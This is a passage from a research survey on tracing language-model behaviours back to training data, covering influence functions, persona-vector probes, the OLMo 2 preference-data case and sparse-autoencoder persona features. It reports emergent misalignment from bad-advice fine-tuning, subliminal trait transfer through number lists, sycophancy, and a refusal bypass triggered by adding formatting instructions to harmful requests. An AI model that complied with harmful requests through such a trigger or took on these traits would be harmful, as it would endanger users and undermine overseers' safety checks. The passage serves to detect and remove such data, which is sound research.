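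The amount of data removed may also affect which method does best. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that LESS, the gradient method, did better than a probe when few preference pairs were removed and worse when many were.

When Kowal and colleagues compared the scores themselves, the three methods that use a direction generally correlated more strongly with one another than the scores that take less compute did with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence had a correlation of between 0.37 and 0.45 with ordinary influence functions on every dataset except medical advice. So targeting a trait direction instead of a set of bad answers can change the ranking considerably, even when both methods use gradients and the same Hessian approximation.

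### Is it the direction or the contrast that helps?

The improvement from Concept Influence may come from subtracting answers without the trait, rather than from using a direction. A persona vector is the difference between answers with the trait and answers without it, so whatever the two sets share cancels out. The ordinary influence function in the comparison used only answers that showed the trait. Sindlinger and colleagues had found that, for some grammatical properties, precision was much lower when they did not subtract the influence on an incorrect sentence.

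An influence function can include such a contrast without a probe. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from a misaligned model and had a judge rate them. They weighted each answer's gradient by its rating minus the question's average rating. If a question had only two answers, rated 9 and 1, their weights would be 4 and −4. Adding up the weighted gradients cancels what all the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice.

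Kowal and colleagues show that Concept Influence is better than an influence function aimed at a few bad answers, but they did not compare it with one aimed at the difference between good and bad answers.

### The half-and-half mix

Another difficulty is that half of each dataset is benign, so a method can do well by separating the bad examples from the benign ones, even if it can't identify which bad examples matter most. The finding that a selected 10% or 20% makes a model more evil than the full dataset is therefore not surprising, because a good selection contains almost nothing but bad examples.

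A safety classifier can separate bad advice from good without access to the model under investigation. Paulo and colleagues tested WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers, on an equal mix of good and bad advice. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one, was 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet they report that filtering by EK-FAC worked better, so a filter's effectiveness depends on more than how well it separates good advice from bad.

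They also ran a harder test, in which every training example was bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again. They ran each filtering experiment 12 times, using four sets of starting values and three orders of the data. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 9, and they counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned. The table gives approximate misalignment rates.

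| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random fifth | Almost no change |
| Most influential fifth, by EK-FAC | 40% |
| Least influential fifth, by EK-FAC | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, by WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful fifth, by WildGuard | 47% |

EK-FAC could distinguish harmful examples with larger effects from those with smaller effects, but WildGuard mostly could not. Paulo and colleagues also divided the data into tenths by influence and trained a model on each. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the model trained on the most influential tenth than for one trained on a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the model trained on the least influential tenth.

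Part of this difference may be due to how well the models learned to give bad advice. After training on the least influential fifth, a model gave bad advice in the training domain slightly less than 80% of the time, down from about 95%. Even so, the experiment is a better test of attribution than one where half the examples are harmless. It used no persona vectors, so it does not show whether a probe could rank harmful examples by their effects.

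### Time per thousand examples

Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset. The last column is based on the assumption that time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Time for a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 s | 16 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 s | 39 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | 13.5 days |
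| Influence function | 1,161 s | 13.4 days |

The vector filter was 20 times as fast as the influence function, and the projection difference was eight times as fast. The times for the two gradient methods don't include calculating the inverse Hessian. Including it would widen the gap, although a developer can save the result and reuse it for later queries.

Some of the speed difference probably comes from the software, though. A forward pass takes about a third as much computation as a gradient, so based on computation alone, the vector filter would be only about three times as fast. The influence-function program processed one text at a time, and compressed gradients like those of LoGra or TrackStar would be much faster to search.

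A program can also save the activations and reuse them. At two bytes per number, an activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 KB, so activations for a million examples would take about 8 GB. Scoring them for another trait then takes one dot product per example. An index of compressed gradients can also be reused, but TrackStar's entries are about 30 times as large.

### Filtering a real fine-tuning dataset

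The other main experiment used OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people. About 2% to 3% of the data is toxic. Kowal and colleagues wanted to find examples that would teach a base model, Qwen2 7B, to follow instructions without making it more evil. They ranked the English conversations with each method, kept the ones that seemed safest, and trained models on them. They measured ability with MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

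| Training data | Evil score | MTBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| Whole dataset | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5%, by vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The vector filter did best overall, and it produced the best single model with only 5% of the data. That model was as capable as one trained on the whole dataset, and its evil score was 0.3 points above the base model's, compared with 1.8 points for the other.

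This result is useful, but its explanation is uncertain. Evil scores rose with the amount of training data, so a smaller dataset would probably give a lower score however the researchers chose it. Kowal and colleagues don't describe a model trained on a random 5% of the data. Such a model might also have reached a score near 67, since learning the format of a conversation may not take many examples. The comparison with the other three methods gives some reason to think the vector filter's choices mattered, but without a random control it is hard to say how much.

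The differences in safety are also small. A fall from 2.3 to 0.8 is 1.5 points on a scale of 100, and the average doesn't distinguish a few vicious answers from many slightly unpleasant ones. With scores this low, a minor quirk in how the judge rates ordinary answers could matter. Language models also helped choose both the answers that define the persona vector and the queries for the gradient methods. If these models and the judge make the same errors in identifying evil, those errors can affect both the selection of the data and the final score.

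Some evidence suggests that such judges are reasonably consistent. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between ratings by their judge, Qwen 3 32B, and those by GPT-4.1-mini. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report high agreement between GPT-4.1-mini and human raters on persona traits. These checks make it unlikely that the large changes in misalignment are artefacts, but they give less reason to trust a difference of 1.5 points.

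### Traits that leave no mark in the activations

The hardest case for a probe is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers can instruct a model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. If they then fine-tune a copy of the original model on those lists, the copy also comes to prefer owls.

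Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether a model's activations reveal the hidden preference before training. They ran the original model on 512 lists from a biased copy and 512 from an unbiased one. The average difference between the two sets of activations did not correlate with the direction for the animal. The unbiased lists were the original model's answers to the same kind of request, so this difference is close to an average projection difference. So neither low-compute score is likely to identify such data.

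When Hadley and Gultepe created the bias by steering, the gradients of the loss with respect to the activations did correlate with the animal's direction, clearly in Gemma 2B and less clearly in Llama 3.1 8B. So replacing the gradient with a difference in activations can lose a signal that the gradient contains. But when they created the bias with a prompt, they found no useful signal in the gradients either. The study used only two models and, in most experiments, eight animals. Hadley and Gultepe also point out that they knew which directions to look for, and that an investigator usually would not.

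Another score that takes little compute does find a signal in data from prompted models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much more likely an answer is when the model is instructed to show the trait than when it has a neutral instruction. If the log-probability of a list is −20 with the owl instruction and −23 with a neutral one, the gap is 3, so the owl instruction makes the list about 20 times as likely.

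For single examples, this gap was a poor guide to what the model learned. Its correlation with the effect of one training step on the example was between 0.05 and 0.27. Sorting the examples into ten groups by gap and training a separate model on each group for 200 steps gave a much stronger correlation, 0.77 to 0.85, between a group's average gap and its model's movement towards the trait. Averaging over a group cancels much of the noise in the individual scores.

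## Can a probe trace a behaviour that nobody planted?

In most experiments on probes, researchers trained a model on data they had chosen for its bad effects, then checked whether a method could find that data. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri instead traced a safety failure that arose by accident when Ai2 trained its OLMo 2 7B model on 378,341 preference pairs. Removing the pairs their probe ranked highest reduced the failure by more than half. Attempts to do the same for other behaviours have mostly worked less well.

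### Why planted behaviours may be too easy to trace

Fine-tuning on narrow data leaves traces that ordinary training may not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have an unusual property, including several with emergent misalignment. They ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference in activations. When they translated this average into words, it often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts were unrelated to finance.

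Their explanation is that the examples in a narrow dataset all share something, so the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations the same way on every text. Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning set removed most of the effect, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

A model learns many things at once from a production preference dataset, so there is no single shift for a probe to detect. A method that finds planted data might therefore fail on real data. But Minder and colleagues tested whether a model's activations reveal what it was trained on. They did not test ranking training examples, so their warning applies to attribution only by analogy.

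### The failure in OLMo 2

Ai2 built the preference pairs automatically. Models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one. If GPT-4o graded a compliant answer to a harmful request above a refusal, the resulting pair trained OLMo to comply.

Before preference training, the model refused almost all the harmful requests in the study. Afterwards, it still refused them on their own, but sometimes complied when they included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Standard safety tests would probably miss this because they present harmful requests without such instructions.

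Xiao and Aranguri measured the behaviour on 120 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 100 answers to each prompt, had GPT-5-mini score each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and counted scores above 50 as harmful. The rate of harmful answers was 7.63% after preference training and close to zero before it. The rate varied widely between requests, and the model complied with one example request 95% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had the same weakness, with a harmful response rate of 25%, but Xiao and Aranguri did not retrain that model to test the causes.

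A human annotator checked 250 answers that the judge had labelled harmful and 250 that it had labelled clean, and agreed with the judge on 90.6% of them, leaving 47 disagreements. If ten of these were harmful answers labelled clean, then 4% of the 250 answers labelled clean were harmful. This matters little for comparing models, but it makes very low rates less reliable as absolute figures.

### Comparing answers before and after training

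The method represents both the change in behaviour and each training pair as a difference between two activation vectors. As before, a(p, r) is the average activation for answer r to prompt p. Then

behaviour vector = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀)

datapoint vector = a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)

Here r₀ is the answer the model gave before preference training and r₁ the answer it gave afterwards. The training pair has a prompt x, an accepted answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. A pair's score is the cosine between the two vectors.

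Suppose the behaviour vector is (3, 0). A pair whose accepted and rejected answers differ by (3, 4) scores 0.6, and a pair whose answers differ by (−2, 0) scores −1, so it pushes the model the opposite way. A pair with a difference of (0.03, 0.04) also scores 0.6, even though its two answers have nearly identical activations, because the cosine depends only on the direction of the difference, not its size.

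The datapoint vector is similar to the projection difference, but it uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. It is quicker to compute because both answers are already in the dataset, so the model doesn't have to generate one.

All the activations come from the checkpoint before preference training. The later checkpoint contributes only the text of r₁. Xiao and Aranguri also tried taking the activations for r₁ from the later checkpoint, but the resulting vector worked less well for steering.

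They built the probe in four steps:

1. Generate 8,000 harmful requests with Grok, a language model from xAI, and write versions with added formatting instructions.
2. Sample 100 answers to each version from both checkpoints, and have GPT-5-mini score them all.
3. Keep the requests that produced harmful answers only from the later checkpoint and only with a formatting instruction. There were 150 of these.
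4. Compute a behaviour vector for each of the 150 and average them.

Adding the average vector to the earlier checkpoint's activations at layer 20 raised its harmful response rate from zero to 29% on harmful requests with a formatting instruction, but had little effect on those without one. The alternative version of the vector raised the rate to 19%. So the probe captures something specific to the combination of a harmful request and a formatting instruction, at least when used for steering.

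### Looking for behaviours without a hypothesis

To build the probe, Xiao and Aranguri had to know which behaviour they were looking for. They also tried to discover behaviours they didn't already know about. They computed a behaviour vector for each user prompt in a random set and a datapoint vector for each training pair in another, then filled a matrix with the cosine between every behaviour vector and every datapoint vector. An invented example with three prompts and three pairs shows what the matrix can reveal.

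| | Pair that prefers complying | Pair that prefers refusing | Pair that prefers a longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Harmful request 2 | 0.45 | −0.40 | 0.05 |
| Greeting | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Ward's method, a clustering procedure, starts with each row as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the squared distances within groups. The first two rows, which are the harmful requests, merge first because they are 0.12 apart and the third is at least 0.78 from either. Applying the same procedure to the columns groups the training pairs.

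In the OLMo 2 data, the model used more bold text on one group of prompts and gave longer replies to greetings in another. Separate measurements confirmed both changes. For example, the average number of bold markers per answer rose from 1.1 to 6.1 after preference training. A third group contained harmful requests that the earlier checkpoint had refused and the later one answered. These prompts matched training pairs in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. Similar groups appeared when Xiao and Aranguri drew new random samples.

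Clustering therefore revealed that preference training had made the model more compliant with harmful requests, even though nobody had specified this behaviour in advance. It is less clear whether clustering would have revealed the role of the formatting instruction, because the third group mixed prompts with and without such an instruction, and a person would still have to read them and spot the pattern. The paper describes the behaviour as surfaced by the method, but in the Goodfire version of *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri say that they first noticed it in the LMSYS prompts, many of which share a distinctive format, and that they don't claim clustering alone would have found it again.

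They later applied the same procedure to OLMo 3 7B and found a group of harmful role-play requests. The harmful response rate on these prompts rose from 39.3% to 70.0% with preference training. They took the prompts from a group where the two checkpoints had already given different answers, so the rise on role-play requests in general may be smaller.

### Removing and switching the pairs

To test whether the top-ranked pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri either removed them or switched their labels, so that the rejected answer became the accepted one. They then repeated all of preference training from the earlier checkpoint. They compared the probe with random selection, with LESS (which compares compressed gradients) and with a language-model judge. The table gives harmful response rates, and the rate with the original data was 7.63%.

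| Intervention | Pairs changed | Random | LESS | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 3,000 | 6.78% | 3.75% | 5.13% | 3.48% |
| Removed | 12,000 | 8.18% | 3.10% | 3.30% | 3.90% |
| Removed | 30,000 | 6.67% | 5.78% | 2.86% | 3.61% |
| Switched | 3,000 | 7.68% | 6.71% | 6.38% | 6.89% |
| Switched | 12,000 | 5.16% | 2.57% | 6.33% | 4.63% |
| Switched | 30,000 | 4.96% | 2.51% | 1.66% | 3.73% |

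Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, cut the rate of the behaviour by 62.5%. Removing random pairs had very little effect, so the chosen pairs contributed to the behaviour.

Switching the same 30,000 pairs cut the rate by 78%, but switching 30,000 random pairs achieved almost half of that reduction, bringing the rate down to 4.96%. This is probably because switching random pairs weakens everything preference training teaches, including this behaviour. The maths scores fit that explanation, as accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.5% to 68.2% after switching the probe's pairs and to 68.5% after switching random ones.

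Removing pairs had fewer side effects. Without the probe's top 30,000 pairs, the model scored 72.9% on GSM8K and 71.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 70.9% originally. It refused 9.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, up from 6.8%, but removing random pairs also raised the refusal rate, to 8.8%.

The results don't establish which ranking method is best. The paper's margins of error, such as 0.36 points either side of the 7.63% baseline, cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. They also look too narrow, because even 12,000 independent answers would give a margin of about 0.48 points. The three random-removal models differ by up to 1.5 points, which is a rough guide to how much retraining alone can change the rate. The best removal results for the probe (2.86%), LESS (3.10%) and the judge (3.48%) differ by less than that,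 and LESS and the judge removed fewer pairs to reach theirs.

Oddly, removing the probe's top 12,000 pairs lowered the rate to 3.30%, but switching them left it at 6.33%, higher than the rate after switching 12,000 random pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that switching needs a minimum number of corrected pairs to overcome the noise. But switching a pair removes the bad example and adds a good one, so it should work at least as well as removal. Variation between training runs may be part of the explanation.

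They also traced the behaviour to the models that had written the training answers. For each of the 20 models, they calculated what share of its accepted answers appeared in the top 3,000 pairs. Removing every pair involving the four models with the highest shares reduced the harmful response rate to 2.33%. A variant of the probe, which scores each pair by its best match among the 150 separate behaviour vectors, identified a partly different set of four models, and removing their pairs reduced the rate to 1.17%.

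Removing the judge's four models gave a rate of 3.03%. The probe's four had written the accepted answers in 26% of all pairs, compared with 8% for the judge's four, so some of the probe's advantage could come from removing more data. Still, OLMo 2 did about as well on GSM8K when retrained without the pairs involving the probe's four models (72.1%, compared with 72.5% originally), so a developer could reasonably start an audit by checking which source models supplied the suspicious answers.

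### Was the probe necessary?

Ranking all the pairs with the probe took 12 hours on an H100 and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the judge cost $500 in fees. These figures leave out the work of building the probe, so Xiao and Aranguri describe it as ten times cheaper "once trained".

That work required generating and scoring 3.2 million answers, with 100 from each of two checkpoints for each of two versions of 8,000 requests. The judge scored about 757,000 answers for its $500, so scoring 3.2 million at the same price per answer would cost about $2,100. The real cost was probably lower, because a word limit kept the answers short. LESS used the same 150 requests as its queries, so it shares this expense, but the judge does not. For a single investigation, the judge may have been the cheapest of the three. The probe becomes more attractive with repeated use because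 saved datapoint vectors can be compared with new behaviours, although each new behaviour needs its own set of prompts.

The judge is a useful baseline because it uses no information about the model under investigation. GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both answers in each pair, and the pair's score was the accepted answer's rating minus the rejected answer's. The judge's instructions did not mention formatting, and a second version that also rated how well each answer followed instructions did no better. Yet when Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, using the judge's ranking cut the rate by 54%, while using the probe's cut it by 33%.

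This suggests that the pairs were easy to recognise. The probe's top-ranked pairs mostly had crude or sexual prompts, with an accepted answer that complied and a rejected answer that refused. Someone who suspected this kind of mislabelling could, with almost no effort, search the rejected answers for stock refusal phrases and check the matching prompts. Xiao and Aranguri did not try this. They chose the behaviour partly because they thought it had no simple marker in the text and would therefore be hard to attribute. The model's compliant answers do lack such a marker, but the rejected answers in the training data often had one.

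The study also does not establish why a formatting instruction triggers compliance. Many top-ranked prompts contained detailed instructions about tone and format, which might have taught the model to put such instructions ahead of safety. Testing this would require removing the pairs with formatting instructions in one run and the pairs without them in another.

### Other behaviours in production data

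The preference data in Dolci, the dataset Ai2 used for its next generation of models, OLMo 3, had a similar problem. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, instead of a probe, to find pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests. Training on Dolci made four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, less likely to refuse such requests. Aranguri co-wrote the paper, so this is not independent confirmation.

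Reward shaping is an alternative to removing the pairs. It keeps the data but subtracts a penalty from the training reward when an answer expresses an unwanted concept. Of the methods compared, it was the only one that fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. Removing pairs can only stop the data from teaching a behaviour, whereas a strong enough penalty can train the model against it. Tracing the cause of a behaviour may therefore be useful even when removing data isn't the best way to change it.

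Few developers release what this kind of work requires. According to Ai2 (2026), the researchers needed the individual preference pairs, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipe. Xiao and Aranguri give the same reason for studying only OLMo.

Sycophancy has been harder to trace. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the probe method to it and reports that filtering failed. This may be partly because the replication took the activations for the new answers from the later checkpoint, a version of the method that Xiao and Aranguri had found weaker. But the paper's main claim is that neutral data can transfer sycophantic agreement. If so, there may be no small set of sycophantic pairs to remove. Bhalla and colleagues also used a probe of this kind to search Dolci and found little clearly sycophantic data outside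 a group of physics questions. Their model was already sycophantic before preference training, which changed it only slightly, so comparing answers from before and after that stage can't explain the sycophancy it already had.

The most direct comparison of planted and unplanted behaviours is in Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They first mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the half of the mix that it ranked highest and retrained the model.

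| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The activation-shift method adapts Xiao and Aranguri's idea to data without preference pairs. It compares how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on a training example with how it changed them on the queries.

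Rosser and Lee then used the same methods on seven behaviours that appeared when they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples of Ai2's own instruction data. These included presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% of examples generally worked no better than removing a random 10%. Only about 0.2% of the examples told someone that their feelings or concerns were valid, but removing the 10% ranked highest for that behaviour did not make the model say it less.

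Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours, to varying degrees. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them from the instruction-like data in an earlier training stage, and that almost any further training as an assistant brings them out. Their experiment may not represent full training well, though, because they used LoRA on only 1% of the data, and the resulting model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3.

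Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Training on coding problems did not increase refusals, removing the examples chosen by the probe or the judge reduced them, and adding top-ranked examples to the coding data restored them. Xiao and Aranguri's pairs had weakened this same behaviour in OLMo 2, so their success may depend on having picked one of the few behaviours that a limited set of examples teaches.

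## What do sparse autoencoders add?

A probe can score training examples only for a trait that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns many thousands of directions in a model's activation space without labels. People interpret each direction afterwards, so an SAE can reveal a pattern in the training data that nobody thought to look for.

### From activations to features

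For the activation vector x of one token, an SAE computes

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here σ sets negative values to zero, and the entries of a are the features. Training adjusts the weights so that x̂ comes close to x while only a few features are active. To limit the number of active features, one can add a penalty proportional to the sum of the features or keep only the k largest. For example, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE that turns the 4,096 activation values of Llama 3.1 8B into about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active on each token.

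Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both are exact, but the penalty is proportional to the sum of the coefficients, which is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) labelled each feature by giving a language model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't, and asking what the first ten have in common. They then represented each text by the highest value each feature reached on any of the text's tokens. With a public SAE, this takes one forward pass per text plus a little extra computation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE's first matrix multiplication adds about 7% to the computation of a forward pass.

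A developer can rank training examples by one feature, which works much like the vector filter but uses a direction from the SAE in place of a persona vector. They can also group the examples that share a feature. Finally, they can compare how often each feature is active in two datasets or two models, which isn't possible with a probe.

### The toxic persona feature

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, then took three steps:

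1. Run both versions of the model on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and list the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
2. Steer the model with each of these features, and keep the ten that control misalignment most strongly.
3. Read the texts that activate those ten features most.

The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it is active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features are active on sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

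Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining. When the fine-tuning data contains bad advice, strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss because it makes bad advice more likely, but it also affects answers to unrelated questions. If so, the behaviour comes from both the bad advice in the fine-tuning data and the pretraining texts from which the model learned the character.

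The evidence about those older texts is only suggestive. The quotations came from public datasets, not from the data used to train the SAE, and the researchers did not retrain GPT-4o without such texts. Steering shows that a direction affects the model's answers, but not which training data the model learned it from.

In models fine-tuned on different mixtures of good and bad answers, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were bad. Misalignment itself appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer can therefore use the feature to detect that a dataset contains something harmful before ordinary tests do, although this experiment did not use it to pick out the harmful examples.

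The first step relied on prompts already known to reveal the problem. When Wang and colleagues compared the models on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that rose most. A person could have spotted them by reading 100 descriptions, but would still have needed a test for the behaviour to find out which features control it.

### Training on the texts that activate a feature

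Vetter and colleagues also trained models on such texts. They repeated the comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and found 25 features that could induce misalignment through steering. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% at most from fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features from the same lists had almost no effect.

They then ranked a million web documents by their average activation of 23 features. The documents came from OLMo 3's pretraining data, because the developers of the four models have not published theirs. Nobody knows whether the models saw these documents. Many of the top-ranked ones were about villains, coercion or domination, while others shared only a mocking tone.

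Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of the 23 cases. To test for misalignment, Vetter and colleagues chose three features and used language models to filter the documents, write a user prompt for each document and remove web clutter. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new prompt and answer, using each document only as inspiration. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training on 1,000 examples at the same learning rate, with the highest share from fine-tuning on bad advice for comparison.

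| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents that activate the feature | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic answers inspired by those documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic answers inspired by random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Bad advice | 27.5% | 35.0% |

Training on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. It also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. But with fewer documents and a lower learning rate, both models stayed mostly coherent and misalignment was below 1%.

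Synthetic answers had a larger effect when they were based on documents that activated the feature, so the ranking did pick out content that matters. But the difference for Gemma 3 was about 15 answers in 240, and the researchers fixed the training seed, so variation between runs could account for part of it. The experiment also adds data to a finished model, whereas only changing the pretraining data would show whether such documents created the feature. Vetter and colleagues therefore call their attribution correlational.

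### Choosing the right feature

Vetter and colleagues found that the features whose activation rose most during fine-tuning were no better than the others at inducing misalignment when used for steering. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found a similar problem in four model-SAE pairs. They switched off single features and checked whether the model's output moved in the predicted direction. Predictions from gradients were right in 91% to 97% of cases where there was any effect. Predictions from a linear probe, which uses how features vary with the behaviour, were right in only 17% to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

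Guo and colleagues studied how features affect outputs, not how training data affects them. But a feature that accompanies a behaviour may not produce it, so someone who picks a feature for that reason may rank training examples by the wrong one.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, measured what training on an example does to the features, instead of how strongly its text activates them. They fitted a regression that predicts from 75 features how likely Llama 3.2 3B is to begin an answer with "I can't". For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they took one gradient step, measured the changes in the features and in that probability, and calculated the resulting change ΔW in the regression's weights W:

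score(z) = Σ ΔWⱼ · Wⱼ, summed over the 75 features

If two weights are 2 and −1, and an example changes them by 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 2 × 0.1 + (−1) × 0.2 = 0. The example strengthens one relationship and weakens the other, but these effects cancel in the total and are visible only in the separate terms.

Habibi and colleagues used the separate terms to find examples that mainly affected features they weren't meant to affect. Retraining without these examples improved accuracy over training on the full dataset, but the gain was small, at most 4.5 points. The regression was also only slightly useful for predicting refusal. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 69.6% of prompts, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

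### Grouping influence scores by feature

A list of influential examples doesn't show what they have in common. Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to sort the examples into groups, each containing the texts that activate one feature, and added up the influence scores within each group.

They tried this on Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning it on the opinions dataset. The query was the earlier example of an answer about buying a weapon, which also mentions privacy law. With an ordinary influence function, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence, which targets the "evil" direction, the top groups concerned slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, criminality and the apocalypse. Almost all the influence in these groups came from the bad half of the dataset.

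Kowal and colleagues computed the influence scores from Qwen's gradients but grouped the texts with an SAE for a Gemma model. They took the SAE from Neuronpedia, a public library of SAEs, and name its model as "Gemma-3-9B Instruct". Google did not release Gemma 3 in that size, so they probably mean Gemma 2 9B, which has a public SAE at layer 20, the layer they used. The groups therefore describe the training data as a Gemma model represents it and don't show which features Qwen uses.

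They also report that the top Concept Influence group scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top group for the ordinary influence function. This ratio has no clear meaning, because the ordinary influence function estimates a change in loss and Concept Influence estimates a change in activation along a vector. Doubling the vector's length would double every Concept Influence score without changing the ranking. The share of a group's influence that comes from bad examples is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the units.

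In another experiment, Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups of training data, starting with the most influential, and retrained Qwen. Removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence reduced the evil score more than removing those chosen by the ordinary influence function. The difference was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

This supports Concept Influence, at least for one model and one dataset. It is weaker evidence for the SAE, because both methods used the same features to form groups. The top fifth of the groups ranked by Concept Influence already contained 70% of the examples, so removing whole groups is imprecise. Concept Influence became clearly better at identifying bad examples only after half the data had been removed, by which point a perfect ranking would have removed every bad example.

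### Comparing two datasets

Jiang and colleagues used an SAE to find differences between datasets and unexpected patterns within one. The SAE comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which only processes the texts, so they can come from any source. To compare two datasets, the researchers calculate the share of texts in each dataset that activate each feature, then list the features whose shares differ most. A language model then summarises the list.

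They compared this with asking a language model to read pairs of texts and describe the differences. On answers from different chatbots, the SAE found larger differences on average, and the language-model methods cost two to eight times as much. The SAE is cheaper partly because its features can be reused, whereas a language model has to read the texts again for each comparison.

Within a single dataset, they look for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

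NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i)·p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts that activate feature i, and p(i, j) is the share that activate both. If two features each occur in 1% of texts and occur together in 0.8%, the NPMI is 0.91, where 1 means they always occur together. The method drops pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because they are uninteresting. This filtering matters because 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs.

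On 10,000 examples from Tulu 3, the method linked mathematical prompts to a feature for "hope" in the answers, many of which contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model that searched the same data for correlations had missed this link. When Jiang and colleagues gave new prompts to the model trained on Tulu 3, it used the sentence most often for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes for coding questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model, never used it. The researchers did not retrain without these examples, but the sentence is so specific that the fine-tuning data is almost certainly its source.

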